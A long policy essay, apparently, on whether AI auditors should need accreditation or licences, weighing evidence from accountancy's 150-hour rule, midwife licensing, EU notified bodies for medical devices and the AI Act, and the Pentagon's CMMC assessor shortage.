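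Buyers in that market would have struggled to compare auditors. Still, 75 of the 152 respondents ranked accreditation last among their regulatory priorities. Most respondents were not auditors, so the ranking may not simply reflect auditors' dislike of being examined.

Some prominent practitioners now badly want accreditation. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", because an impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether someone has done the work. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the field's infrastructure. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that in every engagement she works out with the client what "good" means. This is often unavoidable because no standard exists, but it means the client helps set the criteria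 for its own evaluation.

This evidence comes from a handful of interviews published by a group that campaigns for IVOs, and both founders would gain from a credential that their own firms could get. Their account of clients' difficulties is still plausible, and it is what Akerlof's argument predicts.

*Outsider Oversight* supports accreditation with a comparison of thirteen audit and inspection schemes in other American industries. In six of them, including those for organic food, children's products and company accounts, the audited business picks and pays an outside auditor. All six have accreditation, while the four schemes in which a regulator chooses public inspectors have none. Governments seem to ask for accreditation when they let companies choose their auditors, but the comparison doesn't show whether accreditation works.

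The paper has more direct evidence on training. Supply-chain audit teams with more training found significantly more violations. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. A credential would probably improve audits if it required AI auditors to train in this way, but it might not if it required a multiple-choice exam instead.

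### The audit firms' case for rules

In November 2026, two audit-firm executives asked for rules in response to the White House accord, which does not define "qualified auditor". In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) warned that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wanted minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and methods, and independent review of their work. The article discloses that Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

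Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN similarly argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. A-LIGN sells accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Sullivan also leads the working group that wrote a body of knowledge for AI auditors, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025).

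Sullivan is making Akerlof's argument as a seller who says his own product is good. The argument could be entirely right, but established firms would profit from a rule that shut out good competitors as well as from one that shut out only bad auditors, so their support doesn't help much in telling which kind of rule it is. Desai did add that assurance must not become so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

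### Could reputation, repeat business or liability do the same work?

Reputation can keep a firm honest if the firm earns more over time from its good name than it could make now by cutting corners. Reputation already has some of this effect in AI. Fathom reports that a Fortune 100 company looking for an evaluator calls one of a few recognised names. This helps the company, but capable new firms that are still unknown don't get called, so relying on reputation can concentrate the market.

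*Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which auditors with public recognition for accuracy tended to be more accurate than others, particularly when they had conflicts of interest. In AI, everyone named as "best in class" by more than one survey respondent had published at least one audit. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA said she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". An auditor whose reports stay private has a reputation mainly among clients, and some of them will pay for an auditor known to be lenient.

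Repeat business tends to make this worse. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. An auditor who returns every year gains useful knowledge of the developer's systems, but also has more future fees to lose by upsetting the client.

Liability is more promising, since it would give auditors a reason to be both competent and honest. But somebody has to discover the bad audit and trace a loss to it, and a rejected job applicant is unlikely to manage either. Fathom also says it is almost entirely unresolved whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using an approved system pays when that system causes harm. Open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field, so this remedy, too, can reduce the supply of auditors. Brown wants clearer rules and specialised insurance, which would help.

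None of the three replaces a credential for a client who wants a good audit but has never bought one. Together they might work better than a credential against auditors who deliberately go easy on clients, if outsiders can see the work and courts are willing to hold auditors responsible.

### Does a competence credential cure a conflict of interest?

A credential alone doesn't ensure an honest audit. An exam can show that an auditor can find a fault, but not that the auditor will report it to a client who is paying for the audit. Arthur Andersen had plenty of qualified accountants when it audited the energy company Enron, but it also earned consulting fees there and feared losing a lucrative client. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Changing who pays the auditor can work better. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, paying auditors from a common fund made pollution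 audits more accurate.

A credential can help with conflicts of interest if auditors can lose it. Suppose going easy on a client protects $100,000 of future work. If an auditor's accreditation is worth $1 million and an inspector has a 5 per cent chance of catching the bad audit, the expected loss is $50,000, so leniency is profitable. If the chance is 15 per cent, the expected loss rises to $150,000 and leniency loses money. A regulator that wants honest audits therefore has to check finished audits. *Outsider Oversight* cites evidence that inspections by the board overseeing American company auditors improved audit quality by pushing weaker firms out.

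The same 5 per cent chance would be enough if the accreditation were worth $3 million, and one way to raise its value is to accredit fewer firms. Limiting accreditation could therefore make auditors more honest, but with higher fees and fewer audits.

### Which failures a credential could fix

The percentages below come from the few dozen auditors in the 2022 field scan, so they are only rough.

| Failure | Could a credential fix it? |
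|---|---|
| Clients can't recognise a skilled auditor | Yes, if it tests practical skill |
| The auditor misses faults through lack of training | Yes, at least in part |
| The auditor helped design the controls under review | Yes, if it includes independence rules |
| The client shops for a lenient auditor | Only if someone inspects finished audits and can revoke the credential |
| The client sets a narrow scope | Only if it comes with a minimum scope |
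| The client withholds data or technical access, as 58% of hired outside auditors reported | No |
| The client ignores the findings; 80% of auditors had recommended changes that never happened | No |

Scope is probably the most important of these for the White House accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A rule about who may audit wouldn't change that. O'Neil raised a related worry in 2022, that narrow audits could mislead technically competent but naive people.

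Credentials can also become unreliable. Training providers and professional associations earn money from the auditors they certify, and Faveri and colleagues warn that competing programmes may lower their standards to be cheaper and faster. Clients who couldn't judge auditors would then have to judge certificates, which is about as hard. Faveri and colleagues want governments to prevent this by setting minimum training and credentialing requirements.

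Somebody has to set and enforce such a minimum, and that brings back the problem of concentration. Akerlof wrote in 1970 that the private institutions that arise to deal with uncertain quality are not small and scattered, so power can become concentrated in them, with bad effects of its own.

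## Do entry requirements cut the number of practitioners, and do they raise quality?

Entry requirements usually reduce the number of practitioners. In recent American studies, licensing an occupation cut the number of people working in it by 17 to 29 per cent. The effect on quality varies much more. Fewer mothers died in childbirth after American states and cities licensed midwives, but requiring an extra year of college for accountants produced no detectable improvement in quality. None of this evidence comes from AI auditing.

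### How entry costs thin out a field

A requirement is costly even for people who can meet it. Suppose an AI auditing credential lasts three years and requires 300 hours of coursework, a $5,000 fee and liability insurance at $10,000 a year. Two people are considering it, a machine-learning engineer who could otherwise bill $200 an hour and a compliance officer who could otherwise bill $50. Each would do five audits a year.

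| Cost over three years | Engineer | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework, in lost earnings | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Fee | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Insurance | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $95,000 | $50,000 |
| Per audit | $6,333 | $3,333 |

If the compliance officer and the engineer both found auditing only just worthwhile before, they will now leave unless fees rise. Fees do rise as people leave, because clients compete for the remaining auditors. Suppose they rise by $5,000 an audit, which is enough to keep the compliance officer but not the engineer. The engineer, who is probably better at finding faults in a model, goes back to building models. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, describes the same danger for accountants, since a year's delay costs the most to people who could earn the most elsewhere.

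The result changes if skilled people can meet the requirement faster. If a practical exam replaces the coursework, and the engineer needs 60 hours to prepare while the compliance officer still needs 300, the engineer's cost drops to $47,000, or about $3,100 an audit, and both stay. This is the reasoning behind the economist Michael Spence's theory of education as a signal. If able people can meet a requirement more easily, employers can learn something about people's ability from their willingness to meet it. Compulsory classroom hours lack that advantage because experts have to attend as many as beginners.

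Other requirements deter different people. Insurance requirements are hardest on occasional auditors. Someone who does five audits a year can spread a $10,000 premium across them at $2,000 each, but an academic who does one has to recover all of it from a single client. An experience rule can shut out people who are willing to pay, because they must first find a qualified firm that will hire them. Independence rules make firms choose between advising a developer and auditing it. A firm that earns $600,000 a year from advising a developer, and could earn $150,000 from auditing it, will turn down the audit. The rule is meant to keep advisers from auditing their own clients, but it also reduces the supply of auditors.

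### Who shapes the entry rules?

Established practitioners gain when fewer people can compete with them, and they often help write the rules for newcomers. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that professions use licensing standards to restrict entry and raise their incomes, with little or no improvement in quality. George Stigler argued more broadly in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation that benefits them. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021), licensing persists under this theory because its benefits are concentrated. A licence holder might gain thousands of dollars a year from a rule that costs each client very little, so the holder has much more reason to lobby than any client does.

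New rules also tend to exempt people who are already in the profession, which economists call grandfathering. American accountancy is an example. In the 1980s a candidate for the certified public accountant (CPA) licence, which accountants need to audit public companies, typically had to complete 120 semester hours of college, or about four years. Congress was then holding hearings on why several companies had failed soon after auditors approved their accounts. Barrios recounts that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), facing the threat of federal regulation, proposed its own reforms. One was to require 150 hours from new members, starting in 2000. In 1988, 84 per cent of the existing members who voted backed this requirement, which would not apply to them.

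The content of the extra year also partly reflected universities' interests. Oklahoma's first bill on the rule required the additional hours to be graduate courses, and it failed after lobbying by four-year universities, many of which couldn't offer such courses. The bill passed once legislators changed the wording to allow 30 more hours of higher-level education.

The reply to Friedman is that a rule can benefit the people who wrote it and still be a good rule. Clients who can't judge an auditor need some assurance of minimum skill, as Leland's model implies, and honest accountants have a legitimate reason to want bad competitors gone. Both theories are consistent with the 1988 vote, and both predict a fall in the number of accountants. They differ on whether the remaining practitioners are better, so quality is more useful to measure than numbers.

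### An invented market of 200 auditors

Even a credential that raises average quality can leave clients with fewer sound audits. Suppose 120 competent people and 80 incompetent people want to audit AI systems. The competent people always produce sound audits, and the incompetent people never do. Clients can't tell who is competent, so they choose auditors at random.

A state now introduces a compulsory licence. The cost puts off 40 per cent of each group, leaving 72 competent and 48 incompetent applicants. The exam passes 90 per cent of the competent applicants and 30 per cent of the others. About 65 competent and 14 incompetent auditors pass, and the competent share of the field rises from 60 to 82 per cent.

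If each auditor can do five audits a year, the field's capacity falls from 1,000 audits to 396. Whether that matters depends on how many audits clients want.

| Audits demanded | Licence? | Audits done | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | No | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| 400 | Yes | 396 | 324 | 72 |
| 900 | No | 900 | 540 | 360 |
| 900 | Yes | 396 | 324 | 72 |

At a demand of 400 audits, the licence is clearly worthwhile, because almost every client still gets an audit and 84 more of the audits are sound. At a demand of 900, clients get 216 fewer sound audits and 288 fewer unsound ones, which leaves 504 requests unmet. The licence is then worthwhile only if the harm from an unsound audit is more than 0.75 times the benefit of a sound one (216 divided by 288).

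Whether real audits pass that threshold depends on how people use them. If a hospital relies on a dangerous system because of a bad audit, the harm could far exceed the benefit of a typical good audit, but a bad audit that is filed for compliance and never read mostly wastes money.

The result also depends on who stays away and how well the exam works. The table below keeps demand at 900 and changes one assumption at a time.

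| Assumption | Sound audits lost | Unsound audits avoided | Harm needed to justify the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 216 | 288 | 0.75 |
| 50% of competent and 30% of incompetent people don't apply | 270 | 276 | 0.98 |
| The exam passes 60% of incompetent applicants | 216 | 216 | 1.00 |

In both variations the licensed field still has a higher share of competent auditors than the open one. A regulator who looked only at that share would consider the licence a success.

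This result depends heavily on the assumption that clients choose auditors at random. The 120 competent auditors could have done 600 audits between them, and demand was only 400, so if clients had known whom to hire, every client could have had a sound audit without licensing. The example also ignores higher fees, which would bring some auditors back and lead some clients to go without an audit.

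### How many people do licences keep out?

Licensing rules for many jobs differ between American states, so economists can compare their effects. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung looked for occupations that need a licence on one side of a state border but not the other. Neighbouring counties probably have similar wages, employers and customers, so a difference in how many people do the job is more likely to come from the licence.

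Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared areas along state borders and estimated that licensing cuts the share of workers in an occupation by 27 per cent. A simpler comparison of whole states gave 17 per cent. The border estimate was between 28 and 33 per cent when they changed the comparison occupation, the year or the source of licensing data.

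The border comparison may exaggerate the total loss, because workers can move across the border. Suppose two neighbouring counties each have 100 opticians, and 14 move from the licensed county to the unlicensed one. The licensed county now has about 25 per cent fewer opticians than its neighbour, although the region hasn't lost any.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) also found a large effect, without relying on borders. It used national survey data to compare each occupation in a state with the same occupation elsewhere and with other jobs in that state. It estimated that moving from no licensing to complete licensing reduces employment in an occupation by 29 per cent and raises wages by 15 per cent. Those who remain work 3 per cent more hours, which makes up for very little of the loss. In the invented market, the extra hours would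 add only about twelve audits a year.

Their study also found some evidence that customers get something in return for higher prices. For every $10 that licensing added to prices, customers were willing to pay about $8 more for the service, which left them slightly worse off. Practitioners lost more, because higher wages covered only about 60 per cent of the cost of their required training. Overall, licensing reduced the occupation's combined value to workers and customers by about 12 per cent.

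These figures apply to jobs that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants and security guards. The average effect on what customers would pay was more favourable in occupations that more states license. Kleiner and Soltas extended that pattern to estimate that licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by 50 per cent in jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine, which would be enough to make licensing worthwhile. They estimated no increase for jobs that no state licenses. That group still includes AI auditing, but it also includes waiting tables and working a till, so its average is a poor guide to the effect of licensing AI auditors.

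Kleiner and Soltas's calculation also leaves out harm to third parties. They give the example of construction, where a passer-by may be hurt by work that someone else bought. The customer's willingness to pay then understates the value of safety, as it does for AI audits. A licence that looks wasteful to the people paying for it could still be good for everyone else if it makes audits more accurate.

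The effect of stricter requirements is harder to study than the effect of having a licence at all. In the border comparison, Blair and Chung found no clear additional loss of practitioners from exams, compulsory training, continuing education or a longer qualifying period. But each requirement applied to only a few occupations in their data, and in the state comparison a qualifying period of more than a month doubled the loss. The best evidence on making an existing licence stricter comes from accountancy, the profession from which AI auditing is borrowing methods most heavily.

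### What an extra year of college did for accountants

Florida adopted the 150-hour rule in the 1980s, most other states followed after the AICPA's vote, and the last began enforcing it in the mid-2010s. Researchers can therefore compare states that had the rule with states that didn't yet. Candidates had to pass the same national exam before and after the change, so the comparison measures the effect of the extra education, not the value of having a licence.

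Barrios examined exam records by university from 1984 to 2004. The rule reduced the number of first-time candidates by about 15 per cent. The number who failed all four parts fell by 14 per cent and the number who passed all four in one sitting fell by 10 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the rule, the stronger candidates it deterred would have become accountants, while many of the weaker ones would have failed the exam and stayed out of the profession anyway.

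The raw pass rate makes the rule look misleadingly good. The share of candidates passing all four parts rose from 16 per cent without the rule to 17 per cent with it, mainly because fewer weak candidates sat the exam. But the average number who passed all four parts at each university's sitting fell from 3.75 to 2.87.

Barrios then used the online résumés of about 17,600 CPAs from 11 states to test whether the rule produced better accountants. Those who qualified under the rule did not get promoted faster, make partner sooner or stay longer at their firms than comparable CPAs who qualified without it. They were also no more likely to remain in public accounting. Their job descriptions, which Barrios used as a rough measure of writing skill, were slightly shorter and about equally complex.

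The extra year may still have helped. Barrios planned the sample to detect changes of roughly 10 to 25 per cent, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. Promotion also depends partly on how accountants compare with their colleagues, so if the rule made all of a firm's new accountants 5 per cent better, the firm would not necessarily promote any of them sooner. Speed of promotion does reflect some differences between accountants, though, since those with master's degrees were promoted faster.

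The result may be weak because most states added no compulsory accounting or business courses, so candidates could fill the extra hours with a second major or unrelated classes. A year of supervised audit work, or of training in how companies commit fraud, might have done more. The result is good evidence against adding years of study for their own sake, but much weaker evidence against requiring relevant training.

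It is also the most discouraging case for anyone who hopes a stricter requirement will at least do no harm. Suppose a new rule removed 15 per cent of the competent and 15 per cent of the incompetent auditors from the invented market. At a demand of 900, clients would get 30 fewer sound audits and 20 fewer unsound ones. The rule would be a net benefit only if an unsound audit did more than 1.5 times as much harm as a sound one did good, in which case the average audit was already worse than no audit.

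Entry also fell 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others, according to *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023). Parental income and the availability of financial aid seemed to explain the gap, so the rule partly selected for people who could afford another year of college. The rule did not reduce misconduct by CPAs either, according to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*.

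Chicago Booth also describes a March 2026 working paper by Anthony Le and Parth Shah, who separated general credits from credits in accounting. Where states demanded more accounting-specific credits, accountants were much less likely to move into other kinds of work, and they earned less. Le and Shah explain that specialised study is worth little to other employers, which weakens an accountant's bargaining position. Students who foresee this have another reason to choose a different career. Specialised training may still be better for audit quality.

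### Why the states are retreating

In May 2025 the AICPA and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy approved a new model law that lets candidates qualify with a bachelor's degree in accounting, two years of experience and the exam (NASBA, 2025). The older route requires five years of college and one of experience. Both routes take six years, but candidates on the new one spend the fifth year earning a salary instead of paying tuition.

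Ohio had already changed its law that January. By June 2026 about 42 states and Puerto Rico had followed, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025, since updated). Missouri's governor signed a similar bill in July. In August, Hagy (2026) reported in *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill* that the District's bill was awaiting a 30-day congressional review. Most states have kept the 150-hour route as an alternative.

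Stricter entry rules protect sole practitioners from competition, but they also leave large firms with fewer recruits to fill vacancies. A shortage can therefore turn part of a profession against its own entry requirements. The AICPA had pushed for the stricter rule, and the retreat came 37 years after its vote.

It is too early to say whether the change will end the shortage. Undergraduate enrolment in accounting grew by 8.9 per cent in the year to spring 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *Accounting undergrad enrollment up 9%*), but this was the third consecutive year of growth, and the trend began before the licensing changes (Vien, 2026, *RIP, 150-hour rule*). Layoffs at some accounting firms and wider use of AI may mean that employers need fewer accountants. The shortage still seems real in Vermont, where the number of active CPAs fell from about 1,400 in 2019 to 1,200 in fiscal 2025.

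It is also too early to know whether the new accountants will be any worse, because a student who graduated in 2026 and takes the new route can't qualify before 2028. Some of the students CFO Dive interviewed worried about preparation for the exam or lower-quality audits, and others worried that easier entry would hold down salaries. The worry about salaries is consistent with Friedman's argument that restricting entry raises incumbents' pay, which these students would soon share.

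Employers may keep asking for the old 150-hour standard for a while after legislators have removed it, particularly when some states still enforce it and an accountant might want to move. Steven Zuniga, a new graduate in Chicago, told CFO Dive that when students raised the new rule with firms, the firms replied "no we want the 150".

### Why did licensing work for midwives?

At different times between 1900 and 1940, many American states and cities began requiring midwives to hold a licence, so researchers could compare death rates in places with and without the requirement. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that licensing midwives reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 per cent and may have slightly reduced infant mortality. They call this the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health.

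Conditions were unusually favourable for entry requirements to improve midwifery. Many midwives had little formal training, and doctors already knew that clean hands and instruments prevented fatal infections. The accountants affected by the 150-hour rule had less room to improve, because they had already faced four years of college and a hard exam.

Maternal deaths were also easy to count from historical records, and the count didn't depend on patients' opinions of their midwives. Most studies of licensing have to use less direct measures of quality.

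One such study, *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024), used data from a large online platform where Americans hire people for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. The platform showed customers each professional's prices and reviews, and whether it had verified their licence. The study found that demand responded more to reviews than to licences. There was some evidence that customers treated the two as substitutes, so a licence mattered less when they could read about someone's previous work.

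Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers did not give better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again. This is fairly strong evidence that stricter rules did not improve anything customers could see, though it can't rule out hidden benefits. A homeowner can tell whether the electrician arrived on time and the lights work, but may not discover dangerous wiring for years.

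Clients cannot easily judge the quality of an AI audit. They can rate an auditor's speed and courtesy when the report arrives, but a missed fault may come to light much later or never. Client ratings could even help companies shop for lenient auditors. Reviews would be more useful if they came from people who had checked the work.

### What carries over to AI auditing?

Entry requirements would almost certainly reduce the number of AI auditors too, but probably not by the same proportion. If qualifying costs $60,000, an electrician can spread that over a thirty-year career, at $2,000 a year. An AI auditor whose qualification is out of date after three years has to recover $20,000 a year. Someone who can earn a high salary building models, and audits only occasionally, has even less reason to qualify. A demanding AI credential could therefore drive away a larger share of people than the 15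 per cent that the accountants' rule did.

Experience rules suit a young field particularly badly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody in December 2026 could have five years' experience auditing it. A five-year rule would have to count other work, such as auditing financial controls or older software. That would admit people with long careers in neighbouring professions ahead of those who have spent the last three years testing language models.

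An exam can also go out of date, and accountancy is a poor guide to how fast a profession will notice. If an AI credential required skill in a testing method that later proved unreliable, every new auditor would have to learn the method until the issuer changed the syllabus. Auditors who had already passed would have little reason to press for a change, especially if it meant retaking the exam.

A new field also has fewer incumbents to protect, which might help. But the exemption for existing practitioners matters more when almost everyone is new. If the first AI licence exempts all current auditors from testing, it will certify the incompetent ones it was meant to exclude. If it exempts none of them, work will stop until the first exam results come out. A temporary licence, with a practical test within a year or two, would limit both problems.

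Cheap credentials could even bring some people into the field. Blair and Chung's evidence that licences reduce the number of workers is weaker for Black workers than for white workers, and they cite earlier work suggesting that a licence can act as a signal for people whom employers might otherwise underrate. They also cite Marc Law and Mindy Marks, who studied the introduction of licensing in selected occupations between 1870 and 1960 and found no fall in the numbers of women and minority workers. Because that study covers licences when they were new, it is closer to AI auditing's situation than a study of long-established ones. In a market where big clients turn to a few familiar names, an unknown auditor might gain more from a licence than it costs. The accountants' rule had the opposite effect on minority candidates, presumably because a fifth year of college is a very expensive way to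 get such a signal.

Location matters less for auditors who can test a model remotely, unless each state creates its own licence. Blair and Chung cite an estimate by Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner that state-specific licences reduce workers' moves between states by 36 per cent, while national ones have no such effect. An AI auditor with clients in ten states could need ten approvals even if they never relocate. Recognition across states would reduce the number of approvals needed without lowering the standard.

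Nearly all of this research concerns individuals, but several AI credentials go to organisations. A large firm can spread $100,000 of compliance costs over 400 audits, which adds $250 to the cost of each. For a five-person laboratory doing five audits a year, the same costs come to $20,000 an audit. A credential for organisations may therefore drive out small firms even if the number of qualified people barely changes, and can create bottlenecks at the approved firms that remain.

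The main reason to expect entry requirements to improve the quality of AI audits is the similarity to midwifery, where bad work can also seriously hurt people. But midwifery examiners had proven practices to test. AI auditing has some, such as checking error rates separately for different groups, but there is much less agreement on how to establish that a frontier model is safe. A narrow exam on methods that demonstrably find faults is more likely to repeat the midwives' result than requiring a long general education.

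The effect of an entry requirement also depends on when it is introduced. While clients are hard to find, as in the 2022 survey, the market resembles the hypothetical one with demand at 400, and a good exam would lose few sound audits. Compulsory audits push demand towards 900. A regulator that sets a standard while work is scarce could easily mistake a lack of complaints for proof that the standard does no harm, and then struggle to train enough auditors when demand rises.

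## What happened in fields where only approved bodies may audit?

Approving organisations instead of individuals has led to shortages in some fields and dependence on a few firms in others. In European medical devices and American defence contracting, governments required far more assessments than the approved bodies were ready to do, then postponed the deadlines. In credit rating and company auditing, clients could get the work done on time, but a few firms did nearly all of it and became very hard to replace. Approval also didn't guarantee good work. The officially recognised rating agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that soon collapsed.

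### Medical devices in the European Union

A manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body to sell a medical device in the EU, except for the lowest-risk products. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays it. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system without testing the implants.

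The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened the rules for both manufacturers and notified bodies. Manufacturers had to supply more clinical evidence, and every notified body had to apply for designation again. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in examining each applicant.

Designation of notified bodies under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) was slow. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, reports 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Medtech Insight's *New German Notified Body Designated Under EU's MDR* reported 26 at one point, compared with 50 under the old rules. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) reports 50 in 2024. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026), which monitors capacity for the Commission, has since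 surveyed 53.

Meanwhile, every existing certificate was due to expire. McCarty (2022), in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*, reported that more than 17,000 would expire by the end of 2024 and that pending applications outnumbered completed ones by over four to one. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, for manufacturers that applied in time.

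The queue for medical device certificates has stopped growing, but it is still long. By February 2025 manufacturers had filed 28,489 applications and received 12,177 certificates, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. Chen (2026) gives 33,175 applications and 17,549 certificates for October 2025. The gap between the two shrank only from about 16,300 to 15,600 in eight months. At that rate of certification, clearing the queue would take nearly two years even if nobody else applied. The true queue is somewhat shorter, because some of those applications have failed or lapsed.

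A shortage of notified bodies probably caused much of this delay at first. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* described bodies under huge pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed, until the EU relaxed the deadlines. The number of bodies doubled between 2021 and 2024, but the queue remained after the shortage ended, partly because a newly designated body may have few staff and permission to assess only some kinds of device. By the end of 2025, two of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's survey had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

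The product rules also caused delay. A manufacturer without the required clinical data has to wait for a study, even if a notified body is free. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules' complexity. More notified bodies would not have saved a product whose sales couldn't pay for the new evidence. The extension may also have added a little delay by giving manufacturers less reason to hurry.

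It is much harder to tell whether stricter designation made devices safer, because a bad implant can take years to fail. About two-thirds of the certificates that Team-NB's members had issued by the end of 2025 dated from the previous two years. The Commission proposed simplifying the regulation in December 2025, before the effect on safety was known.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also uses notified bodies, but for a much smaller part of its market. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and some policing. For most of these uses, developers assess their own systems, so the vendor of the interview-scoring tool from earlier sections would not need a notified body.

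Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, are the exception on that list. Their developers may assess themselves only if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards, technical standards that the Commission has accepted as a way to meet the law. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

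AI in products such as medical devices falls under the rules for the product. If a scanner already needs assessment by a notified body, that body will assess its AI in the same procedure, and it may well have a queue of ordinary devices to assess.

Designation of notified bodies under the Act began late, and many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities responsible for it. The Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the dates moved to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

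A shortage of notified bodies was only a secondary reason for that decision. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late, although it also cited delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The postponement also covered developers of hiring tools, who were always going to assess themselves and did not need a notified body, which suggests that the shortage was not the main concern.

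The two delays make each other worse, though. Every year without harmonised standards pushes more biometric developers towards notified bodies, which have no agreed standard to assess them against. If the original date had stood, the law would have created the most demand for these bodies when they were least ready.

### Assessors for the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme

American defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. For years they vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under its second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026, contractors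 would have needed a certificate from an approved private assessment firm to win many contracts.

A firm must meet twelve requirements before it can be approved, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, one requirement is to pass the same cybersecurity assessment that the firm will give to clients, conducted by government assessors. Only The Cyber AB (2026), a nonprofit, can accredit the firms, and the IT-audit association ISACA certifies the individual assessors. Each assessment needs three assessors, all of whom must first clear a government background investigation that takes several months.

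In March 2026 the programme had 103 approved firms and 759 assessors, according to the compliance company Secureframe. By August, The Cyber AB counted over 110 firms and over 1,100 assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had a certificate. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that roughly 80,000 contractors would need one, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, put the number above 100,000.

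Davies suspended the second phase on 13 July. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that she compared those companies with about 100 approved assessors and told reporters, "The math just simply doesn't math." Her comparison exaggerates the shortage, because the 100 are firms with several assessors each and the phase would have applied as new contracts came up, not to every company in November.

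Some people in the industry deny that there was a shortage of assessors. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) reports a record 279 new certificates in June and says assessors still had time to spare. Secureframe found that new certificates fell 43 per cent in February while the pool of assessors grew 9 per cent. Both companies sell help with CMMC and so have an interest in contractors continuing to prepare, but their figures are hard to explain if too few assessors were holding up certification. Poireault cites a 2025 survey in which only 1 per cent of contractors felt fully prepared.

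They are probably right about early 2026 but wrong about what would have followed. A certificate lasts three years, so keeping 80,000 contractors certified takes about 2,200 assessments a month, eight times the June record. In teams of three, 1,100 assessors make about 370 teams, and each team would have to finish six assessments a month. The Cyber AB expected there to be enough assessors by the end of 2028, which would have required very fast growth.

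GAO reported in March that the Pentagon had not assessed or documented how it would deal with too little private auditing capacity. Pentagon officials said that leaders could issue waivers, and GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of checking contractors.

Assessors' fees were a smaller part of the problem than the debate suggests. PreVeil, a security vendor, puts an assessment at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized business and attributes the price to the three-person team. If all 80,000 contractors paid $40,000 every three years, the total would be about $1.1 billion a year, but Davies cited a cost to small and medium-sized businesses of more than $7 billion a year. Most of the expense presumably comes from meeting and documenting the 110 requirements, and approving more assessors would barely reduce that part.

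Quality is uncertain here as well. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting*, a law-firm article, describes an official audit that found faults in how the programme had authorised assessment firms, so a long list of entry requirements did not ensure careful vetting. But self-assessment has a poor record too. The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but it is unlikely to have invented an embarrassing story about itself.

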